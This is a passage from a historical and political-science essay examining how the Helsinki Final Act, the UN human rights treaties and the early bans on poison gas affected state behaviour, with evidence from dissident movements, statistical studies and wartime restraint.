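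Soviet leaders did not think the humanitarian clauses mattered much as diplomacy. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told his Canadian counterpart in 1973 that problems with marriages, visas and tourism did not cause wars. But they did see some danger in them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that the final text stunned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Several members objected, including Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB secret police. Gromyko reassured them that "we are masters in our own house". Brezhnev wanted the prestige of having secured the borders.

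Earlier evidence supports this memoir, although memoirs written after the Soviet collapse can exaggerate their writers' foresight. Polish officials had warned in 1972 that Western governments would use human contacts for "ideological infiltration". The CIA's secret assessment *The Evolution of Soviet Reaction to Dissent* (1977) judged that Soviet leaders had taken "a calculated risk". They therefore seem to have noticed the pledge and thought they could manage it. Von Saal, a historian of the Soviet role in the CSCE, concludes that they were sure of their success and underestimated the human rights provisions.

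Many people in the West also thought the promises were empty. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told President Ford in 1974 that the document under negotiation was "meaningless". As Baudet recounts, the *New York Times* called the Final Act a sell-out, and a commentator at *Le Monde* dismissed it as a diplomatic gadget that nobody would read.

A few diplomats foresaw how others might use the human rights pledge. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, told his cabinet in July 1975 that the third basket set a standard by which states would have to let themselves be measured. Thomas Delworth, the head of the Canadian delegation, argued that Soviet leaders had invested too much in the agreement to pretend it had never happened. Those leaders could disown the human rights clauses only by damaging an agreement whose border clauses they valued.

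### From the newspapers to the Moscow Helsinki Group

Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Final Act in August 1975. Alexeyeva (1984), in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, writes that this shocked readers, because the government had previously published human rights agreements only in special editions with tiny print runs. Some people began to cite the Final Act when officials refused them something they needed. Experienced activists were less impressed, because earlier UN documents promised more. One of them called the summit a stunning victory for Soviet diplomacy in Reason's *Diplomatic Delusions*.

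Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had twice lost his job after criticising the government, saw that by making human rights part of an agreement about peace, the signatories had given one another a reason to object to violations. Most of his colleagues had missed this. On 12 May 1976, he and ten others, including Alexeyeva, announced the Moscow Helsinki Group. Its members would collect evidence that the Soviet government was breaking the humanitarian clauses and send it to the signatory governments.

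Three days later KGB officers detained Orlov in the street and read him a formal warning, according to *New "Helsinki Group" Association, 1976* (2017), from an online edition of the dissidents' underground journal, the Chronicle of Current Events. They then arrested nobody in the group for nine months. Alexeyeva thinks they held off because jailing people for monitoring the agreement would have grossly violated it, and the leadership still hoped to gain from it. If she is right, the agreement had a modest, temporary restraining effect.

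During those months people travelled long distances to bring the group their complaints. One was a farm worker whose collective had expelled him for criticising local officials. The group also publicised the cases of Baptists and Adventists whose children the state had taken away because the parents taught them religion. By April 1977 activists had formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. CIA analysts thought the human rights clauses had raised the prospect of a unified opposition for the first time in many years, but noted that most workers, whose grievances were about food and pay, remained apart from it.

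The pledge at first made targets of the people who relied on it most directly. In November 1976 Andropov told the Politburo that Orlov wanted American officials to use his group's material at Belgrade, and that the KGB was taking steps to end the group's work. Arrests began in February 1977. *The Soviet strategy on dissidents* (Financial Times, 1977) reported that by November the authorities had arrested or sentenced twelve members of the monitoring groups. CIA analysts believed the first motive for the crackdown was to silence dissidents before the Belgrade meeting.

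In January 1977, Czechoslovak citizens including the playwright Václav Havel published Charter 77, which asked their government to respect rights it had confirmed at Helsinki. The authorities responded with interrogations, dismissals and prison sentences. The philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the charter's first spokesmen, died that March after a long interrogation. The government thus had to defend punishing people who were quoting its own commitments. But the signatories also quoted two UN human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had ratified, so their campaign cannot be credited to the Final Act alone.

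### A sponsor in Congress and a calendar of reviews

Orlov also needed somebody abroad to use the evidence. Soon after the summit, US Representative Millicent Fenwick met him in Moscow as part of a congressional delegation. She then proposed the US Helsinki Commission, which brought together six senators, six representatives and one official each from the departments of State, Defense and Commerce. Davy notes that Congress set it up despite Kissinger's resistance. Part of the US government now had the permanent job of collecting complaints about the Soviet government.

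The Belgrade meeting opened in October 1977. American delegates used material from the Helsinki groups to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the humanitarian clauses, but European allies would not support them firmly. Alexeyeva calls Belgrade the first meeting of governments at which anyone accused the Soviet Union of human rights violations. The closing document of March 1978 did not mention human rights. Two months later a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile.

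The Moscow group prepared 26 documents for the Belgrade review meeting and 138 for the next one, which began in Madrid in November 1980 and lasted almost three years. By 1982 the police had arrested nearly all the group's members, and the few who were still free closed it down. Meanwhile, the Polish government had imposed martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. The diplomats in Madrid still agreed to hold further meetings of experts on human rights and human contacts, so the schedule of meetings continued after most of the local monitors had gone.

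Alexeyeva writes that Soviet leaders had to choose between losing prestige in the West and losing control of their own citizens, and preferred to lose prestige. In terms of the earlier signing model, the expected penalty for breaking the promise had risen but was still smaller than the loss leaders expected from keeping it.

This changed during the third review, held in Vienna from November 1986 to January 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments made their consent depend on what he did at home. During the talks, Soviet authorities freed political prisoners, stopped jamming foreign radio stations and let more people emigrate. In the concluding document, the states judged their own record on human rights inadequate and strengthened the follow-up by letting any state demand an answer from another about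 a particular case.

In Copenhagen in June 1990, the 35 states went much further and promised free elections at reasonable intervals, a clear separation between the state and political parties, and access for election observers. The following year, in Moscow, the participating states declared that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all of them and not exclusively an internal affair. That contradicted Gromyko's assurance that the leadership would remain master in its own house. The pledges were now more precise and easier to monitor, but they were still not legally binding. Several communist governments had already fallen by the time of the Copenhagen meeting, so its document is evidence of what their successors were willing to promise, but poor evidence of what brought them to power.

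### Did the pledge help to end communist rule?

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act gave opposition movements a common platform and changed the agenda of East-West relations. Activists whose governments would not answer them passed evidence to allies abroad, who pressed their own governments to raise it with the communist ones. Political scientists call this route a boomerang. Repression did more damage to communist governments' diplomatic relations, and independent movements gained standing that helped them challenge communist rule in 1989.

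In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, Snyder looks more closely at the network that carried the evidence and shows how campaigners made human rights central to diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. Bloed's review of the book (2023) highlights her point that activism grew more effective as the movement won over people who could raise compliance in high-level talks. This helps explain why ten years of protest achieved so little before Vienna, where such people had something to offer in return.

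The most obvious objection is that the groups lost. The CIA concluded in a 1985 report, published by the National Security Archive (2016), that open human rights activity had been "effectively repressed". Alexeyeva, who helped found the movement, also conceded that it had not made the government less repressive.

Alexeyeva did find two less obvious results. Muscovites made up about 70% of those who signed protest petitions in 1968 but only 27% of those who protested against the arrests in 1977–78, so support had spread to places where protesting was more dangerous. A small commission linked to the Moscow group also won the release of several people whom the state had confined in psychiatric hospitals. These releases were changes in the state's behaviour, though she attributes them partly to twenty years of earlier campaigning.

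A second objection is that the Soviet bloc collapsed for other reasons. In 1977 CIA analysts thought dissent posed no serious threat to the Soviet system, and they listed food shortages and unrest in Eastern Europe among the leadership's worries. The economy deteriorated further in the 1980s. Albania is a rough comparison, since it had refused to take part in the CSCE and its communists still gave up their monopoly of power in 1990. This shows that a communist government could fall without having signed the Final Act, but it does not refute Thomas, because Albania was copying its neighbours by then.

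The pledge's effect is hardest to separate from that of Gorbachev's own choices. In 1989 he refused to use Soviet troops to save allied governments, although his predecessors had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. If Helsinki influenced that decision, it probably did so through officials around him. Anatoly Chernyaev, later his foreign policy adviser, was astonished in 1975 to learn from an Andropov report that the state held 860 political prisoners and had given more than 63,000 people "prophylactic" treatment in four years. Kovalev, in *Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act*, credits Soviet supporters of the agreement with helping to bring the idea of human rights into the country. He was the chief Soviet negotiator, so his account is partly a defence of his own work. Nobody can know whether these men would have favoured reform without the agreement.

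The evidence supports Snyder's claim about diplomacy better than it supports the claim that the Final Act helped bring down communism. The pledge gave Western negotiators specific demands to make when a Soviet leader finally wanted something from them, and it helped shape the opposition that took over in Czechoslovakia, where Havel became president in December 1989. It may have done more, but there are no cases that would settle the question.

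### Why this pledge did more than a binding treaty

The Soviet Union had ratified the two UN covenants in 1973. They promised more than the Final Act and, unlike it, were legally binding once they came into force in 1976. Yet most Soviet citizens had never seen them, and Alexeyeva recalls that an earlier group of activists appealed to the UN repeatedly and never received an answer. This suggests that legal force was not what mattered most, although the comparison is a little unfair to the covenants because the UN committee that supervised the one on civil and political rights was only just beginning its work.

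Publishing the Act in the newspapers brought in ordinary people, who would not otherwise have known there was a promise to cite. The local groups turned these people's complaints into evidence that foreign embassies could not easily have gathered. The scheduled review meetings gave activists a date to work towards and made Soviet diplomats sit through criticism, but they also gave the KGB a deadline for arrests. Outside sponsors probably did the most to change Soviet behaviour, because only they could offer or withhold things Soviet leaders wanted. They achieved little at Belgrade, where they were divided, but at Vienna they had a conference to bargain with.

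These features have since weakened in Russia. Its government withheld consent for the annual human rights review in 2021, and in January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the dissolution of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had revived in 1989. Russia has also broken the border promises that Soviet leaders had prized, by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

Reassessments around the fiftieth anniversary were nevertheless fairly favourable. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that judgements of the Final Act had become kinder since 1975, when critics complained that the West had recognised an empire's frontiers in return for unenforceable promises. Bürgisser and Zala write that the process "may well have contributed" to the collapse of the Eastern bloc, and the evidence supports little more than that. Zala's foreword also credits the process with helping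 to prevent or contain major wars in Europe until 2022. That is generous, given that the wars in the former Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people in the 1990s.

The monitoring procedures still work in a limited way. In March 2022, 45 states used a procedure created at the 1991 Moscow meeting to send experts to investigate the war in Ukraine. The experts reported clear patterns of violations by Russian forces, but Russia continued the war.

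## UN human rights treaties: what ratification without enforcement changed

The two UN covenants that the Soviet Union ratified in 1973 are among the human rights treaties that most governments have since joined. By 2001, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 191 member states and the Convention against Torture had 124 (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005, *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*). Unlike the Helsinki Final Act, these treaties are legally binding, but a government that tortures prisoners may give up as little by ratifying them as by signing the Act. States joined at different times and with very different records, so researchers can compare how members and non-members behaved over several decades.

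### What a government takes on when it ratifies

The Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, obliges member states to prevent torture by their officials, make it a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects. Each government is supposed to report on its performance every four years to a committee of ten experts. The committee questions the government's delegates and publishes recommendations, but it cannot punish a state that ignores them. Governments can attach reservations, which narrow or exclude particular obligations. The United States, for example, accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only to the extent that its constitution already prohibited such treatment.

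Closer supervision is mostly optional. Under Article 21 a state can agree to let other members file complaints against it, and under Article 22 it can let individuals do so. As Heintze explains, a separate protocol adopted in 2002 requires the states that join it to create national monitoring bodies within a year. The protocol also set up an international subcommittee to advise them.

Other governments have little reason to make up for the committee's weakness. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, notes that a state that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they rarely retaliate as they might over a broken trade agreement. Domestic courts may not help either. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009), by Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton, argues that governments risk less by ratifying where courts are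 ineffective, because victims are unlikely to sue. In the earlier signing model, both the chance of a penalty and its size are small. The reward for signing may be small too, since states do not seem to receive more aid, economic agreements or public praise after they ratify, but even a slight reward is enough to justify signing when it has almost no downside.

### Who ratifies

Hathaway's study covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. She scored torture from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant). Members of the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70, almost the same as non-members at 2.76. The gap was much wider for Article 21. States that accepted complaints under it averaged 2.06, and the rest averaged 2.85.

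Her figures for countries that were at least moderately democratic show why. Each country counts once for every year in the data.

| Torture score | Had ratified the Convention | Had accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

Countries with the worst torture records were as likely as those with the best to have ratified the Convention, but they almost never accepted complaints, as signalling theory predicts. Of the 45 countries that had accepted Article 21, 42 accepted individual complaints in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which kind of complaint governments feared.

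Even the large gap for Article 21 does not mean that accepting complaints reduced torture, because countries with less torture may have been more likely to do so. For example, 50 countries might each have 10 cases of torture a year and another 50 might each have 50 cases. If 40 countries from the first group and 10 from the second ratify a treaty that has no effect, members will still average 18 cases and non-members 42. Comparing only these averages would make the treaty appear to have greatly reduced torture.

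The bias can also make a helpful treaty appear harmful. Suppose that 10 milder and 40 harsher countries ratify, and that the treaty reduces torture by a tenth in each of them. Members then average 37.8 cases and non-members 18.

Hathaway tried to correct for this by controlling for war, population, economic development, democracy and lasting differences between countries. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected, and several whose members appeared to behave worse. But the negative results depended on which controls she used. Members of the Convention against Torture did significantly worse only when she didn't control for lasting differences between countries, while the result for the Genocide Convention was significant only when she did. Among full democracies, ratifying some treaties went with better practices, but ratifying the Convention against Torture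 went with worse ones.

Her explanation for the negative results resembles crowding out. A government that ratifies gets credit for taking the right position, which can relieve the pressure to make difficult changes. She also acknowledged that abusive governments might be more inclined to ratify, or that observers might know more about abuses in countries that had ratified.

Later research supported the first of these possibilities for dictatorships. According to Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), autocracies with a record of abuses are more likely to sign and ratify human rights agreements, which then have at best a small effect on their behaviour. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011) proposed a reason. The Convention makes losing power more dangerous for a torturer, because a later government or a foreign court may prosecute. A dictator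 who signs and continues to torture therefore shows opponents a determination to stay in office. Opposition activity fell in the dictatorships that signed and rose in those that did not. If this theory is right, a dictator's signature signals an intention to break the promise.

### Empty promises and the groups that use them

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International to score each state's record on political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then looked for links between that record and both the number of core UN treaties the state had ratified, out of six, and the number of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with members there. They adjusted for the state's past record, income, trade, population and level of democracy.

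Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that states that had ratified more human rights treaties had worse records than otherwise similar states, and that states with more links to international NGOs had better ones. Guatemala, one of their examples, ratified its first core treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, yet violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. They argue that governments can use ratification to deflect criticism, but that the spread of treaties also makes human rights a standard that campaigners can invoke. They call this the paradox of empty promises.

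The evidence that ratification made human rights practices worse is weak. The negative association between the two halved when the analysis allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year, and chance could explain what remained. That version also left out each country's past record, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The study also could not establish whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent.

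The link with NGOs held up better, but it can't be credited to any particular government's signature, because campaigners can also press governments that have ratified nothing. The NGO measure may also partly reflect how open a society is, since it counts memberships in all international NGOs, not just human rights ones.

### From denial to compliance

Case studies have usually been more hopeful about the treaties' effects than statistical studies. Hug and Wegmann (2012) note that some scholars attribute the disagreement to both theory and method, because researchers who expect norms to matter tend to study individual countries, while those who expect governments to follow their interests tend to use large datasets.

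The most influential account from the first group is the spiral model, which has five phases. Risse and Sikkink introduced it in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, a chapter in a 1999 book they edited with Stephen Ropp.

| Phase | What the government does | What its critics do |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Silences opponents | Try to get evidence to groups abroad |
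| Denial | Rejects foreign criticism as interference | Publicise abuses and lobby other governments |
| Tactical concessions | Frees some prisoners or promises reforms to ease the pressure | Use the new openings to organise at home |
| Prescriptive status | Accepts the norm's validity, ratifies treaties and changes laws | Hold officials to the new rules |
| Rule-consistent behaviour | Normally obeys the rules | Use courts and other institutions to correct violations |

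In the early phases, governments mostly bargain and adapt for selfish reasons. Argument and persuasion matter more later, and eventually habit and institutions make the change last. A network of domestic and foreign activists drives the process by pressuring rulers from below and from outside at the same time, as the Helsinki groups and their Western sponsors did.

The book followed five countries that were well-known successes, including Chile and South Africa, and six that looked much less promising. Guatemala and Indonesia changed more than the researchers had expected, but conditions in Kenya and Tunisia stagnated or worsened. Risse and Sikkink concluded that lasting improvement usually requires some political transformation and the rule of law. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the norm, because a new government may have stopped torturing people for other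 reasons.

British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, in London in 1998 at the request of Spanish judges. His own government had ratified the Convention against Torture ten years earlier, a step that required little of it at the time. Britain's highest court held that, because of the Convention, he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain too had joined in December 1988. The Convention thus helped keep him in custody for more than sixteen months, until the British government sent him home on health grounds in 2000. He died in 2006 without a conviction.

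Hathaway's figures point to a weakness in the original spiral model, which places ratification in the fourth phase, when a government has accepted the norm and is close to obeying it. Many governments ratify while they are still denying or committing abuses. In 2013 Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised the model in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, which focused on the gap between commitment and compliance. They argued that compliance is more likely in democracies, in states that effectively control their territory, and where the officials who made the commitment also control the people who must carry it out. A president may sincerely ban torture but have little control over provincial police. Compliance also depends on how vulnerable a government is to material pressure and how much it cares about its standing.

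### Where courts and citizens can use a treaty

Beth Simmons reached a similar view in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), where she combined statistics with case studies and concluded that ratification improves practice on average. She found gains in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and protection from torture, especially in countries that were neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. In her account, ratification puts a subject on the legislature's agenda, gives lawyers a rule to cite in court and encourages people to make demands. Citizens of a stable autocracy can seldom go to court or make demands safely, and those of a stable democracy usually have other ways to protect their rights.

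Simmons thinks that some governments ratify treaties expecting little pressure to comply, and that they are often wrong. The hopeful view of easy pledges depends on this misjudgement. With human rights treaties, a government's own citizens raise the penalty for not complying by using the treaty against it.

The government's hold on power also seems to matter. *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), by Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter, found that the Convention against Torture improved rights protection under leaders who were secure in office but had no effect under insecure ones. A secure leader has less need to repress and has reason to avoid lawsuits, while an insecure one may see repression as the only way to survive. This does not fully agree with Simmons's findings, since countries between autocracy and democracy often have insecure leaders. Domestic courts are nevertheless central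 to both studies. In a later book covering more than 140 countries over 25 years, Conrad and Ritter argued that researchers also need to examine how treaties affect dissent, because governments often torture to suppress dissidents, as Ritter told Social Work Today (2019).

### Did the monitors become stricter?

All these studies need a reliable measure of repression, but governments hide much of what they do to prisoners. Michael Gilligan and Nathaniel Nesbitt found that reports of torture increased between 1985 and 2003 even as more states joined the Convention against Torture. They found no evidence that the growing membership had reduced torture, according to ScienceBlog.

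In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that figures like these mislead because monitors have become stricter. They look harder for abuses, search in more places and classify more acts as violations. The torture section of a human rights report on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001, according to Penn State, where Fariss worked. Stricter monitoring can make reported torture rise while actual torture falls. If a country has 100 cases of torture and monitors detect 30% of them, they report 30. If it later has 80 cases and they detect 60%, they report 48.

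Monitors became stricter over time, which could make a harmless treaty look harmful. States joined the Convention over many years, so observations of members come disproportionately from the later, stricter years. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had tested for a related problem by comparing reports on a small sample of countries three years before and three years after ratification. They found no systematic increase in the attention given to torture. Their test could detect a jump in scrutiny at ratification but could easily miss a gradual tightening over decades.

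Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a country's true level of respect for rights from many imperfect indicators and allows the standard that monitors apply to change over time. In the new estimates, respect for rights had improved, and its relationship with ratifying the Convention against Torture changed from negative to positive. Fariss (2017) reported a positive relationship for UN human rights treaties more generally.

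Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replied that the improvement came from the model's assumptions. The model gave great weight to rare mass killings and little to more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They got an identical upward trend after replacing all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, and the improvement disappeared when they gave every indicator a similar influence. Their criticism concerns the overall trend rather than ratification, but it matters a great deal for the Convention against Torture, because a fall in mass killings does not show that torture has declined.

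Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, also noted that if treaty membership and respect for rights both rise over several decades, a statistical test can easily find a correlation even if neither affects the other. For example, the end of the Cold War could have reduced repression in many countries that happened to be ratifying treaties at the time.

More recent work supports part of Fariss's argument. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) trained software on successive ten-year sets of human rights reports to learn how the reports' wording corresponded to academics' scores. They also ran an experiment with the people who assign the scores. They found bias in the measures but no sign that the scorers had introduced it, so it probably arose when monitors compiled the reports. The old scores are therefore not reliable proof that treaties failed,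 but this finding does not establish how much behaviour improved.

The UN Human Rights Council's reviews provide a cleaner test of monitoring, though not of ratification. The Council reviews every UN member's human rights record, and officials set the order partly by lottery, so differences between states reviewed earlier and later are less likely to reflect how they behaved before the reviews. Review made governments more likely to release political prisoners and prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to create truth commissions. Governments apparently made visible concessions while avoiding bodies that might uncover more wrongdoing.

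### Treaties of every kind

The broadest evidence comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among 24,096 records from 11 databases and pooled the results of the 82 better studies, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance the only consistent exceptions. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results in other fields, including human rights. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend that governments consider adding enforcement.

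The review also found that the effective treaties worked through socialisation rather than slower legal processes. This finding fits the theory of norm cascades better than the recommendation to add penalties does. But a review cannot remove the selection and measurement problems in the studies it combines, and averages can hide the kind of conditional success Simmons describes.

The case for enforcement also relies heavily on a comparison with trade and finance, where the risk of retaliation or lost business already gives governments reasons to comply. It is unclear who would penalize governments that violated a stronger torture treaty. Such a treaty might also lose many of the members it most needs, just as the worst torturers did not accept Article 21.

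## Chemical weapons: from the 1899 Hague declaration to a verified ban

An army that uses poison gas may have gas fired back at it, which gives governments a reason for restraint that human rights treaties don't provide. Even so, the ban on gas began with an unusually easy pledge in 1899, when governments meeting at The Hague promised not to use a type of shell that none of them had. In 1993, states began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which outlaws the weapons entirely and provides for inspectors to check that their owners destroy them.

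### A promise about shells that did not exist

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the Hague Peace Conference to slow the arms race, and 26 countries took part. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the signatories agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed if a country that had not signed joined either side. The declaration included no inspections or penalties, and a state could withdraw with a year's notice.

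Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it had little significance. No army had developed a gas shell, so nobody had to scrap anything or change a war plan. In terms of the earlier signing model, the loss from complying was close to zero, so even a government that cared nothing for the principle could sign.

The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could judge a weapon that had not been properly tested. According to The Trench, a website about disarmament, he argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. He also found it illogical to protect men from gas while allowing a torpedo to drown hundreds of sailors at night. Mahan seems to have taken the pledge more seriously than many of the delegates who accepted it. Britain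 also refused at first, but joined in 1907.

### Ypres and the failure of the first ban

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French trenches. Cylinders are not projectiles, so German officials could say they had respected the declaration. They also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Their legal defence was weak because a separate Hague rule prohibited poison and poisoned weapons in general.

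It did not persuade the public in Allied countries either. About six weeks later, *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915), in the American magazine Literary Digest, reported nearly universal condemnation there and treated the attack as a violation of the Hague agreement. People were already reading the declaration as a ban on gas, though its text was narrower.

But the condemnation restrained nobody for long. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and from 1916 both sides fired large numbers of lethal gas shells, the weapon the declaration had prohibited. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million more.

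### How a broken ban became a precedent

The political scientist Richard Price argues that the Hague declaration mattered because later opponents of gas built on it. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, on the ground that its use was already illegal. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead.

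Price and Tannenwald explain that the delegates accepted Hughes's proposal because it seemed neither new nor important. It appeared to repeat the earlier bans and left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force because France objected to its submarine rules and would not ratify it. In 1925, however, diplomats reused its clause on gas as the basis of the Geneva Protocol, which was also easy to accept because it looked like a repetition of the previous ban.

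The campaign to ban gas also benefited from chance. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and military gas departments that wanted to avoid being shut down exaggerated what gas could do, and the public fear they created strengthened the campaign.

Price and Tannenwald think the agreements of the 1920s would have been unlikely without the Hague declaration. This is hard to prove, since a million gas casualties might have produced a ban anyway. The 1899 conference also adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers declined to renew it in 1907, and it did nothing to protect cities from bombing in either world war. An early ban that requires little of states is therefore not enough to create a lasting norm. Price's argument is more convincing as an explanation of how the gas ban got its wording and its air of tradition than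 as proof that the ban depended on the declaration.

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force from 1928, closed the loophole Germany had used by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and similar substances, however an army delivered them. It also banned the use of bacteriological weapons. But states could still make and store gas. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others also declared in reservations that the Protocol bound them only towards other members, and that they could use gas against an enemy who used it first. These reservations made the Protocol a promise not to use gas first, like the promise some governments have since made about nuclear weapons.

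The US Senate would not accept even this. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would stop Americans from blinding an enemy with gas for an hour and force them to use bayonets and machine guns instead. Supporters of gas could cite British casualty figures in support of his argument. The Trench notes that Britain officially counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed in the war, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3%, died. The United States did not join the Protocol until 1975.

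The reservations weakened the Protocol as law but may have made it more stable between states that both had gas. If a country knows its enemy has gas and can legally retaliate with it, the penalty for using gas first is large and almost certain. If the enemy has no gas, the penalty depends on what other countries do.

### Ethiopia, China and the Second World War

Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928 and Ethiopia joined in 1935. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians, and the Italian government argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion, and it lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

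Japan began using gas in China in 1937, at first mainly irritants and later mustard gas. It had signed the Protocol but was not bound by it until it ratified it in 1970. But Japan and China had both joined the 1899 declaration, so Japan violated that declaration when it fired gas shells at Chinese troops. The Japanese army left large numbers of chemical munitions behind. In November 2026, Chinese diplomats complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

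Many people expected gas attacks on European cities as soon as war began in 1939. The main powers held large stocks of gas but hardly used it on the battlefields of Europe. Germany's restraint cannot have come from a general revulsion at gas, since the German government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

According to Price and Tannenwald, most historians give three reasons for the restraint: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to use it. The evidence for fear of retaliation is strong. German chemists had invented nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about, but Hitler's advisers believed the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on German cities and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, largely because Germany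 would retaliate with gas.

Price and Tannenwald reply that deterrence is an incomplete explanation, because fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. Something must have made gas seem different. They also say the United States could have used gas on Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective, without risking retaliation, but did not. There was some risk, because Japan could have gassed America's Chinese allies, and until May 1945 an American attack might have led Germany to use gas in Europe. But President Roosevelt had also promised publicly in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, even though the Senate had never approved the Protocol.

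They argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because of the norm. Between the wars, legal and moral opposition helped keep armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon, so they had less equipment and training for it when war came. This is plausible, but it explains the start of the war better than its last years, when several armies had built up large stocks.

Jeffrey Legro offers another explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), which compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to limit all three before the war, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Germany had accepted written rules for submarines in 1936 and soon abandoned them. Legro argues that organisational culture, meaning a military service's settled beliefs about how to win wars, predicts this pattern better than the strength of the rules. The German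 navy wanted to sink merchant ships and the British air force wanted to bomb, but army officers in both countries thought gas suited trench warfare and slowed an advance.

Legro's comparison seriously weakens the case for crediting the Protocol alone, since Germany broke other rules it had accepted. But culture doesn't explain why the same army behaved differently towards different enemies. The Italian army used gas in Ethiopia but later refrained from using it against Britain. Japan used it repeatedly in China but hardly ever against American troops. A longer list of wars shows the same pattern.

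| War | Lethal gas on the battlefield | Could the other side reply with gas? |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, from 1915 | Heavy use by both sides | Yes, within months |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Heavy use by Italy | No |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Repeated use by Japan | No |
| Second World War in Europe | Almost none | Yes |
| Korea, 1950–53 | No confirmed use | Probably not |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Repeated use by Egypt | No |
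| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Heavy use by Iraq | Barely |
| Syrian civil war, from 2012 | Repeated use by the government | No |

After 1918, armies used lethal gas heavily only against opponents who could not respond in kind, as deterrence theory predicts. The Korean War is harder for the theory to explain, because American forces did not use gas even when they were losing badly. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as further cases of non-use. Some of these cases are less clear than they suggest. American troops used tear gas in Vietnam, and the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented how French units pumped toxic gas into caves in Algeria.

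The evidence therefore favours deterrence as the main reason for restraint between well-armed enemies. The norm probably explains some of the restraint elsewhere, but governments often broke it when they badly wanted to win and expected little punishment.

### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

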